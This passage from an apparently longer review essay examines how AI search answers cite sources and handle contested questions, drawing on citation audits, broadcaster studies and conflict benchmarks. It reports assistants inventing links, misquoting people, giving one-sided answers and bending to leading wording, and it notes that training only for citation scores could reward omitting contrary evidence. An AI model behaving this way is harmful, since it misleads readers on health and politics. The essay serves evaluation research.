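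For health questions, the evidence suggests that a list of links is a better source of institutional pages than a written answer. For politics, the difference looks small, and none of the studies here supports a general claim that either format has more credible sources.

### An experiment that could settle it

Most of these comparisons change two things at once. An AI Overview differs from the list below it both in which pages it uses and in how it presents them, so a difference in fairness could come from either. An experiment could separate the two by crossing them:

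| | Shown as a list | Shown as a written answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Pages from the ordinary ranking** | Ordinary search | An answer that uses only the top results |
| **Pages the answer engine chose** | Its sources, without the answer | The usual written answer |

The researchers would need a few hundred contested questions, including some with settled factual answers, some factual questions that are still open, and some disputes about values. Before seeing any output, a panel would list the main positions on each question and, for the factual ones, judge how much weight each position deserves on the evidence. Other raters would then measure how much space each position got, without knowing which system had produced the text.

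Suppose the panel gives 60% weight to the view that fasting works about as well as an ordinary diet, 25% to the view that it works better, and 15% to the view that it is too risky for many patients. An answer that splits its space evenly between the first two views and omits the third is off by 10, 25 and 15 percentage points. Half the total, 25 points, is the share of the answer's space that would have to move to match the panel's weights. The meat question has no correct weights, so the raters would check which positions appear and whether supporters of each position recognise their view in the description.

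The experiment would also need to assign readers at random to the four conditions. Readers given a list learn only from the headlines they see and the pages they open, so the researchers would have to record their clicks and then ask what they think the main positions are and how much support each has. The researchers should also repeat every query on several days.

If answers written from the ordinary search results turned out fair and the usual AI Overviews did not, Google could improve the Overviews by changing which pages they use. If both were slanted, better pages wouldn't be enough, and Google would have to change how the model writes. If readers of the list ended up with the most distorted picture, even though it showed them every position, the case for leaving the judgement to readers would be much weaker.

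## Do the cited sources say what the answer says?

An answer engine can choose good pages and still misreport them. Citations should guard against this, because a patient who can't judge a claim about fasting can open the linked page and check whether the claim is there. If it isn't, the link makes the answer look better supported than it is. Estimates of how often cited pages don't support the answer range from about a tenth of claims to nearly half of sentences, partly because engines have improved since the first audits and partly because researchers counted different things.

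### Scoring the citations

Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, defined two scores. Citation recall is the share of an answer's statements that their own citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of an answer's citations that support the statement they are attached to.

Suppose an engine makes five statements about fasting and cites six pages:

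| Statement | Cited pages | What the pages contain |
|---|---|---|
| People with type 2 diabetes lost weight by fasting | A and B | Two trial reports, each with this result |
| Their blood sugar fell | C | A trial report with this result |
| Fasting can cause low blood sugar in people who take insulin | D | A hospital page with this warning |
| The benefits last for years | E | A report of a successful trial that ended after twelve weeks |
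| Most doctors now recommend fasting | F | A fasting company's blog, which doesn't mention doctors |

The pages fully support three of the five statements, so recall is 3/5, or 60%. Four of the six citations are sound, so precision is 4/6, or about 67%. Liu and colleagues combine the two scores in a harmonic mean, an average that stays close to the lower number. Here it is 2 × 0.67 × 0.60 / (0.67 + 0.60), or 0.63.

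An engine has to do well on both recall and precision. Citing every page on the web for every sentence would give it nearly perfect recall but precision close to zero. If it made ten statements and gave only one of them a citation, to a page that supported it, its precision would be 100% and its recall 10%.

Page E partly supports its statement, since the trial found a benefit but can't show that the benefit lasts for years. Liu and colleagues count a partly supporting citation as sound only if no single citation fully supports the statement but all its citations together do. For the sentence "Fasting reduces weight and blood sugar", a page showing that fasting reduces weight and a page showing that it reduces blood sugar would both count. If the second page were about cholesterol instead, neither would count.

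They also want a source for every statement about the outside world, even "The Pope is Catholic", because what is obvious to one reader may not be to another. Assistants can also get basic facts wrong. In May 2025, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini all told European broadcasters that the Pope was Francis, who had died in April.

For the first audit, 34 people judged answers that Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat gave in February and March 2023. The 1,450 queries included 150 debate questions. On average, citations fully supported only 51.5% of sentences, and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they came with. Answers that seemed more helpful tended to have less accurate citations. Liu and colleagues suspected that some engines were copying closely from their sources, which kept the citations accurate but added text irrelevant to the query. Four engines are too few to establish a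 general rule, and the results are dated, from a time when ChatGPT didn't provide in-line citations.

### Checking AI Overviews claim by claim

Xu and colleagues, who compared the credibility of websites in AI Overviews and ordinary results, also checked whether the cited pages supported the Overviews' text. From 13 March to 21 April 2026, they collected the searches that Google listed as trending in the United States and entered each one in a fresh browser with no history. Of the 55,393 searches, counting repeats, 7,583 (13.7%) brought up an AI Overview. Overviews appeared for 64.7% of searches phrased as questions and 9.5% of the rest.

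The researchers used a language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, for two jobs. First, it split each AI Overview into single facts, replaced words such as "he" with names so that each fact made sense alone, and removed duplicates. This produced about 13 claims per AI Overview. Then it compared each claim with the full text of the cited pages and chose one of five labels:

| Label | Meaning | Example of a claim | Share of 98,020 claims |
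|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | A cited page states the claim directly | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners* | 84.6% |
| Vague | The pages support it only loosely | The 2026 Oscars would end around 10:30 p.m. (the pages gave the usual length of the ceremony) | 4.4% |
| Ambiguous | The cited pages contradict each other | The film *Good Grief* dates from 2024 (one page gave 2023) | 1.4% |
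| Incorrect | A cited page contradicts the claim | The Artemis II mission orbits the Moon (a page explained that it only loops around) | 2.7% |
| Omitted | No cited page mentions it | Tickets for the Coachella festival are on sale at AXS | 7.0% |

The last three labels add up to 11.0%, which Xu and colleagues call the unsupported rate. Omission was the most common failure, about 2.6 times as frequent as contradiction. The cited pages supported every claim in 41.9% of AI Overviews and fewer than half of the claims in 2.7%.

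Two people checked samples of the model's work. Of 1,379 extracted claims, only 24 were faulty, but the model had missed 273 other facts. In the researchers' example, the model turned a line naming four channels that would broadcast an American football event into three claims, leaving out ESPN. They also judged 100 of the labels for themselves and agreed with the model on 98. The other two labels were too generous.

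The 11.0% may still be too high, because the software didn't read the Facebook, YouTube and other social media pages that AI Overviews cited. If those pages supported every doubtful claim they could have supported, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. In the climate category, where most searches were for weather forecasts, only 48% of claims passed. Google takes temperatures from a live feed, and the numbers had often changed by the time the software opened the cited page, so many of the failed claims were probably true when Google displayed them.

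The test was lenient in other ways. It accepted a claim if any page cited in the AI Overview supported it, even if the link next to the claim led to a different page. Citation recall is stricter because it counts only a statement's own citations. Judging single claims also gives higher scores than judging whole sentences. If a sentence contains three claims and each has an independent 89% chance of being supported, the chance that all three are supported is 0.89³, or about 70%. So there has almost certainly been an improvement since 2023, but it is smaller than comparing 51.5% with 89% suggests.

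Support was better on serious subjects, at 94.8% for health, 93.7% for politics and 91.8% for science, possibly because Google applies stricter standards to them. But more than half of the searches were about sports. The health figure rests on at most 74 AI Overviews and the politics figure on at most 162, and the researchers didn't pick out contested questions.

Xu and colleagues found that a source's quality was largely independent of whether it supported the claim it was cited for. A model can misread a respected newspaper as easily as a blog, so Google can't prevent unsupported claims just by citing better websites. They also found that the sources in AI Overviews were more credible on average than the links on the first page of ordinary results, but slightly less credible than the top three links. Half of the first-page links went to social media and similar sites, which lowered the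 page's average.

### What journalists found in answers about the news

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, coordinated a broader test, led by the BBC and reported in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries put questions in 14 languages to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. Their journalists judged about 3,000 answers. The main results come from 2,709 answers to 30 questions that all the broadcasters asked, such as "Is Türkiye in the EU?" and "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?"

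The journalists found a significant problem in 45% of the answers, meaning one that could materially mislead the user. These were the main criteria:

| Criterion | What the journalists judged | Answers with a significant problem |
|---|---|---|
| Sourcing | Whether the cited sources supported the claims | 31% |
| Accuracy | Whether the facts and direct quotations were right | 20% |
| Context | Whether a non-expert would get enough information and the relevant perspectives | 14% |
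| Opinion and fact | Whether the answer made clear which was which, and whose opinion it was | 6% |

They also looked for editorialising, where an assistant adds a slant that isn't in the source and makes it look like the broadcaster's.

The 45% is a share of answers, so it can't be compared directly with the 11% of claims in AI Overviews. An answer counts as faulty if it contains even one bad claim. The comparable figure from the 2026 audit is that 58% of AI Overviews contained at least one unsupported claim, although many of those faults were minor.

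Gemini also raised the average, with significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. It linked to no specific page in 42% of cases, and it often wrote phrases such as "according to Radio France" while linking to another organisation or to nothing. The broadcasters had asked the assistants to use the broadcasters' own material where possible, and they suspect Gemini followed this request only in its wording. Excluding Gemini, about 18% of answers would have had significant sourcing problems, and about 34% a significant problem of any kind.

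The broadcasters have a stake in the result, since they compete with assistants for audiences and want regulators to act. But they published many of the faulty answers, so outsiders can assess their judgement. They also reported that, in the BBC's part of the study, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% in December 2024 to 37% about six months later. The two rounds used different versions of the products and fairly small samples (362 and 237 answers), so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Newer models have since replaced those tested, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

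**Separating opinion from fact.** These problems were the rarest of the four in the table, but they matter a great deal on contested questions. When Czech Radio asked what NATO does, Copilot stated as fact that membership provides "the best security guarantees in modern history". Its source was an interview with the politician Alexandr Vondra. A check for matching words would pass this citation because the claim is on the page, but the page only supports saying that Vondra holds this opinion.

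The opposite mistake is to attribute a view to an organisation that only reported it. Gemini told Canada's CBC that "CBC News emphasizes" the role of climate change in the Los Angeles fires. The answer cited nothing from CBC, and CBC's journalists could find such statements only in interviews with experts. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), a guide to these errors, recommends that assistants attribute opinions clearly and accurately and say when a judgement is their own.

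Some of the questions that caused the most trouble call for judgement. Leaving sourcing aside, 40% of answers about whether Orbán was a dictator had a significant problem, as did 38% of those about whether climate change is getting better, compared with 9% for the number of countries hosting the 2026 football World Cup. The assistants also did badly on facts that kept changing, such as the death toll of the earthquake in Myanmar, where 47% of answers had a significant problem.

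A few months earlier, in March 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University ran a simpler test. It gave eight AI search tools excerpts from news articles and asked them for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The tools got more than 60% of the 1,600 queries wrong. The test measured whether the tools could identify an article, so a tool could fail it and still accurately summarise a page it had open.

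### True, supported or drawn from the page

A claim can be true without support from the cited page, as many of the weather forecasts probably were, or false even though the page fully supports it. Copilot told CBC that NATO had 30 members and that Sweden had not yet joined, accurately citing a CBC story from 2023. Sweden joined in 2024, which brought the total to 32. In an answer about bird flu, Copilot cited a BBC article from 2006 to report that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford. Citation precision and recall miss such errors because they only measure whether the cited pages support the claims.

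A true claim may not have come from the page cited for it, even if the page supports it. For example, a language model learns in training that fasting can be dangerous for people who take insulin. It could write that warning without consulting a source, and the software could then find a hospital page that supports it.

Google's own account of its links is compatible with this. *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews* (Schwartz, 2026) reproduces the main steps from a document that Google added to its guidance for website owners. The model writes its response from the search results and then cites pages that support the information, a step Google calls "corroboration". The system balances relevance and quality with a clear layout and diverse sources when choosing which of these links to display and how.

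Google's *Attribution and Factuality in Search Generative AI Features* also covers how the company checks that responses and links are accurate, and what publishers can do about misattributed content. According to Schwartz, Google checks responses before showing them and continues to evaluate its systems afterwards. The 11.0% figure for AI Overviews doesn't measure how well these checks work today, because it dates from the spring and Google brought a newer model, Gemini 4 Hydrogen, to its search engine in November.

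In this account, a link means that a page agrees with the text, but the model may have relied mainly on another page that isn't displayed. A researcher who controls the retrieved pages could test whether the model used a page by changing a detail in it, such as the length of a fasting trial from twelve weeks to two years, and asking the question again. If the answer still gave twelve weeks, the model hadn't taken that fact from the page. The audits described here instead compared finished answers with unedited pages.

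Whether the model used a source to write its answer or the software found the source afterwards hardly matters to the patient reading the insulin warning, because she can check it on the hospital's page either way. It matters more when an answer concludes that fasting is better than an ordinary diet and cites five pages. If the model reached that conclusion by weighing the pages, they are its reasons. If the software found them afterwards because they agreed, they show only that five such pages exist, which is true of almost any opinion about diet.

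### How a perfectly cited answer can mislead

The Belgian broadcaster RTBF asked Gemini how long Vladimir Putin had been president. The answer cited two pages from the Kremlin and one from the Russian embassy in Ireland. RTBF's journalist objected that these sites don't mention the two constitutional changes that allowed him to stay in office so long. A reader who opened all three links would not have seen that anything was missing.

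Accurate citations can also mislead readers about medical evidence. Suppose twelve trials have compared fasting with an ordinary diet, and three found an advantage for fasting while nine found none. An answer that accurately describes only those three, in three sentences that each link to the right report, has 100% citation precision and recall. Readers will conclude that the evidence favours fasting, because neither score depends on the pages an answer leaves out. An audit called DeepTRACE found citation accuracy of roughly 40% to 80%, but an engine could do far better than that and still mislead people about a dispute.

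The scores can even reward one-sided answers. Suppose an engine writes "Fasting lowers blood sugar more than an ordinary diet does" and cites one trial that found this and one that didn't. Under the rules of Liu and colleagues, the second citation doesn't support the sentence, so precision falls to 50%. In the 2026 audit of AI Overviews, the claim would be "ambiguous" and count as unsupported. If the engine deleted the link to the second trial, it would get full marks under both methods. It could also get full marks by writing that the trials disagree and citing both. A developer who trained a model only to raise these scores couldn't tell from them whether it had learned to report disagreement or to leave out contrary evidence.

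An answer can also be selective about what it takes from a single page. One that reports a trial's result but omits its dropout rate would still get full marks.

To detect selection, a judge has to know what a complete answer would contain. The journalists in the EBU and BBC study often knew this from following the news, which is why they rated context separately from sourcing. Their guide lists omitting an important viewpoint as a separate fault, along with using partisan sources inappropriately. For a medical question, the auditor could compare the answer with a systematic review. For the meat question, she would need a list of the main positions, and drawing one up takes judgement.

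### How much accuracy each view needs

An assistant that only shows sources and leaves the judgement to the reader makes few claims of its own. The annotated list of sources on fasting, for example, included no claim about whether fasting works. But the links have to lead to real pages, and each note has to match its page. ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini all gave the broadcasters some links to pages that didn't exist. An invented link is worse here than in a written answer, because the reader has nothing else to go on. A wrong note about who paid for a trial would also do harm, because the reader would use it to decide whom to trust.

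An assistant that describes the main positions without taking a side must attribute each one correctly. For the sentence "Farmers' groups argue that a meat tax would ruin family farms", the cited page must show that farmers' groups argue this. It need not show that they are right. In the broadcasters' study, 1,053 answers contained a direct quotation, and 12% of those had a significant problem with it. In an answer about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham, Perplexity changed a union leader's "savage pay cuts" to "drastic pay reductions" and kept the quotation marks. The facts are much the same, but her members might not recognise the wording as hers.

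Error rates should also be similar for each side. If an engine misquotes one side 2% of the time and the other 12% of the time, and quotes both equally often, its average error rate is 7%, which doesn't show that it misquotes one side six times as often as the other. An audit of contested questions should therefore report citation scores for each position as well as for the whole answer.

Claims about where the evidence points need the strongest sourcing. For example, "most trials found no advantage" needs a source that has counted the trials. Links to three trials can't support it, even if all three found no advantage. The answer's wording also has to be as cautious as the source's, so it can't turn a review's "may reduce" into "reduces". The audit of AI Overviews counted loosely supported claims as supported, which is reasonable for a film's release date but too lenient for a medical conclusion.

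A verdict can also fail if any one of its premises does. Suppose a conclusion about fasting depends on five claims, each with an 89% chance of being supported. If errors were independent, all five would be supported only 56% of the time (0.89⁵). In practice, errors tend to cluster in particular answers. Xu and colleagues found that 42% of all AI Overviews had no unsupported claims, but if errors were independent, only about 22% of Overviews with 13 claims would have none. The chance that all five claims are supported is therefore probably higher than 56%, and an unsupported claim may still be true. Even so, an engine that gives verdicts needs a much lower error rate per claim than one that only describes sources.

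An average also treats every claim as equally important. An answer on fasting could make twenty claims, with 95% of them supported, and be wrong only about insulin. For a patient who takes insulin, that answer would be worse than one with several mistakes about average weight loss.

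## Can an assistant recognise a real disagreement and report it fairly?

An answer can be one-sided even if every citation is accurate. To avoid this, an answer engine has to notice that its sources disagree and work out why. Two pages may differ because one is out of date, or because their authors disagree about a treatment, and the reader needs a different answer in each case. Tests suggest that language models often fail to tell these cases apart, and that they do worst when the disagreement is real.

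### Five kinds of conflict between sources

*DRAGged into CONFLICTS* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes CONFLICTS, a Google Research test set of 458 queries, each with about nine Google search results. For each query, two annotators with expertise in linguistics separately judged whether and how the results conflicted, then settled their differences. A third reviewed the outcome. The researchers also specified what a good answer should look like for each type of conflict.

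| Type | Queries | Example | Expected behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 161 | When did the Titanic set sail? | Answer directly, without suggesting doubt |
| Complementary information | 115 | Is public transportation faster than driving in cities? | Combine the partial answers, but not as a debate |
| Conflicting opinions or research outcomes | 115 | Is fasting beneficial for individuals with diabetes? | Describe the debate and summarise each view neutrally |
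| Outdated information | 62 | How many countries have recognized same-sex marriage? | Prefer the latest figure |
| Misinformation | 5 | When did season 5 of *Prison Break* come out? | Ignore the source that is wrong |

The annotators distinguished complementary information from conflicting opinions by asking whether one person could reasonably agree with all the sources. Someone can believe that buses are faster than cars in one city and slower in another, but not that people are both fundamentally good and fundamentally evil.

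The researchers took their queries from older test sets known to produce conflicts, so the proportions in the table don't reflect ordinary searches. The category of conflicting opinions includes both disputes about values and disputes that evidence could settle, such as whether paracetamol works better than a placebo.

### Where the difficulty lies

Cattan and colleagues gave several models the queries and search results and had them write answers with citations. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged whether each answer behaved as expected. On a sample of 100 answers, its verdicts matched human ones 89% of the time. The best results came from Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking, a mode in which the model reasons before it answers:

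| Type of conflict | Ordinary instructions | Model classifies the conflict first | Model receives the correct type |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 78.4% | 74.7% | 90.1% |
| Complementary information | 83.3% | 83.3% | 94.7% |
| Outdated information or misinformation | 74.2% | 75.8% | 80.3% |
| Conflicting opinions | 36.2% | 73.3% | 87.9% |

With ordinary instructions, the model behaved as expected on only 36.2% of the queries with conflicting opinions. Checking its citations would not have revealed this, because the search results supported 96% of its factual sentences across the whole test.

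The model could summarise a debate neutrally, and did so 87.9% of the time when given the correct conflict type, compared with 36.2% without it. Having the model classify the conflict first closed 37 points of this roughly 52-point gap, so most of the difficulty came from not identifying the kind of disagreement before answering. Wrong classifications account for roughly the other 15 points.

But the labels may also have indicated what the researchers wanted. Labelling its sources "conflicting opinions" gives a model a cue to describe several opinions, and the ordinary instructions contained no such cue. The 36.2% therefore partly measures how often the model's answers happened to match the researchers' idea of a good one.

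Cattan and colleagues read 40 of the failed answers. On contested questions, the model gave only one viewpoint or leaned heavily towards one of several. On questions with a settled answer, it tended to hedge or offer several possible answers. For example, an answer about *Prison Break* gave the correct start date for season 5, then added that the season "was released" on the date in a faulty source.

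Classifying first lowered the model's score on questions without a conflict from 78.4% to 74.7%. That loss could outweigh the gain if few questions are contested. If a share p of all questions have conflicting opinions and the rest have no conflict, classifying first improves the overall score only when 37.1 × p is greater than 3.7 × (1 − p), which requires p to be above about 9%. A company that looked only at its average score might drop this step even though it had doubled the score on contested questions.

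### Results from newer models

Recognising the type of conflict is still hard. In *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?*, Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) repeated the classification task in October 2026 on 406 of the queries. Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled 61.3% correctly, and the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash got 70.0% right. Answering "no conflict" every time would have scored 35%. Gemini 3.8 Flash's score fell to 66.7% when it reasoned for longer. Flash models are Google's faster and cheaper ones, so the strongest models of 2026 may do better.

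The researchers also tested eleven "decision models", which choose between fixed options instead of writing text. These scored between 50% and 67%. When the researchers replaced the single choice of type with a series of yes-or-no questions, one model labelled 89 of the 102 queries with conflicting opinions as complementary, because it tended to answer that all the sources could be right. An answer engine that made this mistake would present a real dispute about fasting as a set of compatible tips.

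Most of the eleven decision models cost less than half a dollar per thousand queries and replied in under a second, so an answer engine could afford to classify every question. With labels from ten of them, a second model's answers followed the expected behaviour as often as with labels from a language model.

An assistant can recognise a conflict and still give an answer that isn't useful. *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (2026) tested models including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on conflicts in what an assistant remembers about its user. The models often described the conflict but didn't express suitable uncertainty or ask the question that would have changed their advice. A search assistant would fail in the same way if it reported that doctors disagree about fasting without asking whether the patient takes insulin.

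Instructions to be balanced may not help much either. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, gave three models conflicting pages on 100 contested topics and had them write short reports. In GPT-5.4-Mini's reports, 51.3% of the claims were supported by at least one page and contradicted by another. Detailed instructions to hedge, attribute claims and point out conflicts lowered that share only to 50.2%. For Qwen3-32B, the share rose from 53.9% to 55.8%.

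These percentages probably make the reports look worse than they were. If a model writes that one group of doctors recommends fasting and another advises against it, the software may split the sentence into two claims and count both as contradicted. The score also treats every page as equally reliable. On average, only about 15% of the pages that addressed a claim contradicted it, so a model could sometimes have been right to state the claim plainly.

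In a separate experiment, Liu, Halfaker and colleagues had models check their own answers for conflicts with the retrieved pages and then try again. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test of truthfulness rose by one to four points. But one model, asked whether it is illegal to chew gum in Singapore, first answered correctly that only importing and selling it are illegal. It then detected a conflict with several authoritative-looking pages, which said that chewing was illegal too, and switched to their wrong answer.

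### What makes a source convincing to a model

*What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024) studies how models choose between sources. The researchers wrote contested questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, with the help of GPT-4, and used Google to find real web pages that answered yes or no. They showed a model one paragraph from each side and had it answer yes or no from the text alone.

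Each paragraph was paired with at least five opposing paragraphs, and the model was shown each pair in both orders. A paragraph's win rate was the share of these trials in which the model gave the answer that paragraph supported.

The researchers then edited the paragraphs to see what changed the win rate. Adding scientific references or rewriting the text in a more objective tone either made no difference or lowered it. Making a paragraph look more relevant raised it considerably, even by adding an opening sentence that said the text was about the question. A company that sells a fasting plan could exploit this by repeating "Is fasting good for diabetes?" on its page, while a report of a careful trial might never use those words.

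The models date from 2023 and include Llama 2 and GPT-4. They had to pick a side and couldn't see the pages' web addresses or dates, whereas an answer engine can describe both sides and check who published each page. The finding about references is also weaker evidence against the models than it seems, because a language model had added the references to existing text. They weren't evidence of better research, so a careful reader might have ignored them too.

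In a later experiment, *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 freely downloadable models conflicting facts about invented people, places and products, and attributed each version to an invented source. Eleven models preferred both government agencies and newspapers to private individuals and social media users. This is a sensible rule of thumb, but repeating the weaker source's claim could reverse the preference. By Goldman's argument about dependent experts, that reversal is a mistake, because ten copies of one press release shouldn't outweigh a single good trial.

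Schuster and colleagues also let the models reply that the question couldn't be answered. This was the right reply because nothing in the text showed which fact was true, but most models still usually chose one. The test used short tables and multiple-choice questions, and the models were older or smaller than those behind the main answer engines. Developers should test for this weakness, but the results don't show how often their products have it.

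### Debate questions in real products

Grossman and colleagues found that AI Overviews appear often on debate topics, and that about a third of those they collected opened with a yes or a no. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) examined whole answers. In August 2025, the researchers put 168 debate questions from ProCon, a nonpartisan website, to nine public systems. Some were ordinary answer engines, and others were deep research tools, which search many times and write a long report.

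GPT-5 labelled each statement in an answer as agreeing with the question's slant, disagreeing with it or neutral. An answer counted as one-sided unless it contained at least one statement on each side. A one-sided answer also counted as overconfident if its language received the highest of five confidence ratings.

| System | Average statements per answer | One-sided | Overconfident |
|---|---|---|---|
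| GPT-5 deep research | 141.6 | 54.7% | 15.2% |
| YouChat deep research | 52.7 | 63.1% | 19.6% |
| Perplexity deep research | 30.1 | 63.1% | 5.6% |
| GPT-5 with web search | 34.9 | 69.7% | 16.4% |
| Gemini deep research | 23.9 | 80.1% | 11.2% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 36.7 | 94.8% | 0.0% |

By this measure, every system in the table gave one-sided answers to most of the questions. The answers seldom sounded certain, but a reader can't tell from cautious wording what an answer has left out.

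Copilot's 94.8% rate of one-sided answers may be misleading, because an answer made up entirely of neutral statements also counts as one-sided. Some of these answers may have taken no side, since only 13.2% of Copilot's statements across the audit were relevant to the question and none of its one-sided answers received the top confidence rating.

Longer answers are also more likely to count as balanced, because a single counterpoint is enough. If every statement had a 2% chance of being a counterpoint, an answer with 24 statements would contain one about 38% of the time, and an answer with 142 statements about 94% of the time. GPT-5's advantage over Gemini could therefore come partly from writing more. But the average length of GPT-5's reports also makes its own result harder to excuse, because more than half of them included no support for one of the sides.

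### When the question takes a side

Many of the questions lean one way. One is "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" The instructions for the model that sorted the statements describe the query as "opinionated". Someone who types the energy question might want arguments for its claim, or might simply assume the claim is true.

OpenAI's rules allow a one-sided answer when the user explicitly requests one, and "why should we ban bottled water?" comes close to such a request. GPT-5 deep research answered it with a case for a ban, and answered "why should we not ban bottled water?" with a case against. The second report cited bottled water's usefulness in emergencies and a university where plastic waste grew after a ban because students bought other drinks. Two people with opposite opinions would each have received a long, sourced report supporting their view.

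Anthropic's test of even-handedness, which compares answers to opposite requests, would probably score these two reports well if they were equally detailed, but DeepTRACE counts such answers as failures. A better answer to either question would give the reasons the user asked for and then add the main reasons on the other side in a sentence or two.

The slant may start in the search itself. According to *Search Shapes Conclusions* (2026), what a deep research tool finds early on affects its later queries, which documents it selects and when it stops. A tool that begins with the harm done by plastic bottles may never search for what happened after a ban.

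Wording also affects models when they don't search. *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) found that six models generally agreed more with a view when the wording nudged them towards it than away from it, including on debate questions, though the size of the effect varied considerably between models. On contested topics, questions that strongly presupposed an answer appeared to push Claude Haiku away from that answer. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), which used questions with one correct answer, found that a model's tendency to follow a user's opinion is separate from its sensitivity to how the user expresses that opinion, so developers should test both.

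The results are more reassuring where science has settled the question. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) tested three freely available models on subjects where scientists agree, and found that they didn't give false balance when a user expressed doubt. A patient who doubts that vaccines are safe may therefore get a firmer answer than one who asks a leading question about bottled water. However, three models are too few to generalise to all assistants.

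### When one side is a conspiracy theory

On some topics, a neutral summary of both sides is a mistake. *Google's AI overviews reinforce some conspiracy theories* (Kasianenko, Nagappa and Gardam, 2026) reports a study from ADM+S, an Australian research centre. For a week in January 2026, the researchers collected Google results about two conspiracy theories. The older one, chemtrails, claims that the trails behind aircraft are part of a secret programme to change the weather or climate. The newer one claims that 15-minute cities, a planning idea for putting shops, schools and other services close to people's homes, are a plot by a global elite to monitor and control residents.

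The researchers compared ordinary searches with searches that used the vocabulary of people who believe the conspiracy theory, such as "15 minute city segregation". The loaded searches produced noticeably different AI Overviews. Most of these rejected the conspiracy theory, but they often only called it misinformation, without giving the facts or arguments that might persuade a doubtful reader.

Google's Overviews handled chemtrails fairly well and rarely mentioned the theory. On 15-minute cities, 12.5% of the Overviews presented false claims as one side of a legitimate debate. The chemtrails theory has been around since the 1990s, and Google demoted problematic results about it after criticism in 2015. When a theory is newer, there are fewer good pages for a system to find. For a similar reason, *Just Asking Questions* (2025), a study of chatbots, tested four emerging conspiracy theories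 as well as five that others had thoroughly debunked.

It is also hard to say where legitimate debate about 15-minute cities ends. A shopkeeper may oppose traffic restrictions, and a resident may worry about cameras, without believing in any plot. One Overview in the study says that critics focus on "control" and that the line between convenience and surveillance can blur. That sentence lends the conspiracy theory some credibility, but it also describes a privacy concern that reasonable people have. A good answer would report the objections to traffic rules and cameras separately from the claim of a plot, and explain why there is no evidence for that claim.

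The ordinary results for the loaded searches also included links to YouTube videos and Facebook posts that promoted the theories. Google replied that the vast majority of AI Overviews are accurate and that, like traditional search, they try to match web content to the words in the query. This matching is the weakness, because a person who searches in the vocabulary of a conspiracy theory is more likely to find pages by people who believe it.

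### What the tests assume

CONFLICTS and DeepTRACE partly assume that an assistant should set out the main positions and take no side. For all 115 of its queries with conflicting opinions, CONFLICTS expects a neutral summary and counts a strong lean towards one view as an error. But the evidence may favour one view. Trials suggest that paracetamol helps with some kinds of pain and does little for others, such as low back pain. An answer that explained this would be more useful than one that gave "it works" and "it doesn't" equal standing.

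The fasting question has the same problem. CONFLICTS quotes three of the passages it retrieved. One reports small studies in which people with diabetes lost weight and needed less insulin. Another calls fasting an effective treatment for type 2 diabetes. The third says the diet is not recommended for people with diabetes, children or pregnant women, among others. A neutral summary could make this general warning look like a research finding that contradicts the studies. An assistant that said which view the evidence favours might fail the test. CONFLICTS doesn't record which view that is, so we can't tell how many of Gemini's failures were of this kind.

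DeepTRACE doesn't check whether answers are correct, so a confident, accurate answer to a settled question could count as both one-sided and overconfident. An annotated list of sources on fasting would also count as one-sided, even if half the sources supported each side, because notes such as "sixty adults, twelve weeks, paid for by a university" are neither for nor against fasting.

### A test that is fair to all three views

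A fairer test would start with what all three views require. Before seeing any answers, a panel would divide each question into parts and label each part as settled, open, a matter of values or only an apparent conflict. The panel should include subject experts as well as people who hold the competing views. If its members couldn't agree on a label, the test should accept any label that a substantial minority chose.

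Raters would then check whether the answer treated each part as the right kind of question, made the main positions available to the reader, and identified the sources accurately. After that, each approach would get its own score:

| Question | Showing sources | Taking no side | Saying where the evidence points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is fasting beneficial for people with diabetes? | Notes reveal who ran each trial, for how long and who paid | Specialists on both sides recognise their views | Direction and confidence match a systematic review |
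| Who won the 2020 US presidential election? | Pages carry their dates, and the certified result comes first | The answer names Biden and reports the denials as denials | The answer names Biden without hedging |
| Should meat consumption be restricted? | Sources about methane are separate from arguments about government | Farmers and environmentalists both recognise their views | Confidence levels apply to the facts only, not to the choice between values |

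The panel could take its ratings of the medical evidence from GRADE reviews. *Super Research* (2026) uses a related method for long reports. Its "Objectivity Score" compares a report's certainty and its evidence for each side with an evidence map prepared in advance. The score can reward a firm conclusion when the evidence is firm, which a count of arguments for and against can't do.

The test should report false balance and false certainty separately. If half the questions are settled and half are open, an engine that treats every question as a debate would be right half the time, and so would one that always picks a winner. But the two engines would mislead people in opposite ways and need different fixes.

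Each question should also come in three wordings, one neutral and one leaning each way. Jaccard similarity, which researchers have used to compare lists of sources, could measure how far the answers cover the same points. If one answer about bottled water gave only three reasons for a ban and another gave only three against, they would score 0. If both made the same five points and one added a sixth, they would score 0.83. The order of the points could still depend on what the user asked. Explicit requests for one side should be a separate category, since those users want a one-sided reply.

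Finally, researchers should run the test twice, once with pages they supply, as in CONFLICTS, and once with the engine's own search. This would separate faults in the writing from faults in the choice of pages. The second run matters because systems differ in their sources, summaries and wording for the same query, as *Answer Bubbles* (2026) found in a study of 11,000 real queries.

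## Do readers check, and can design make checking easier?

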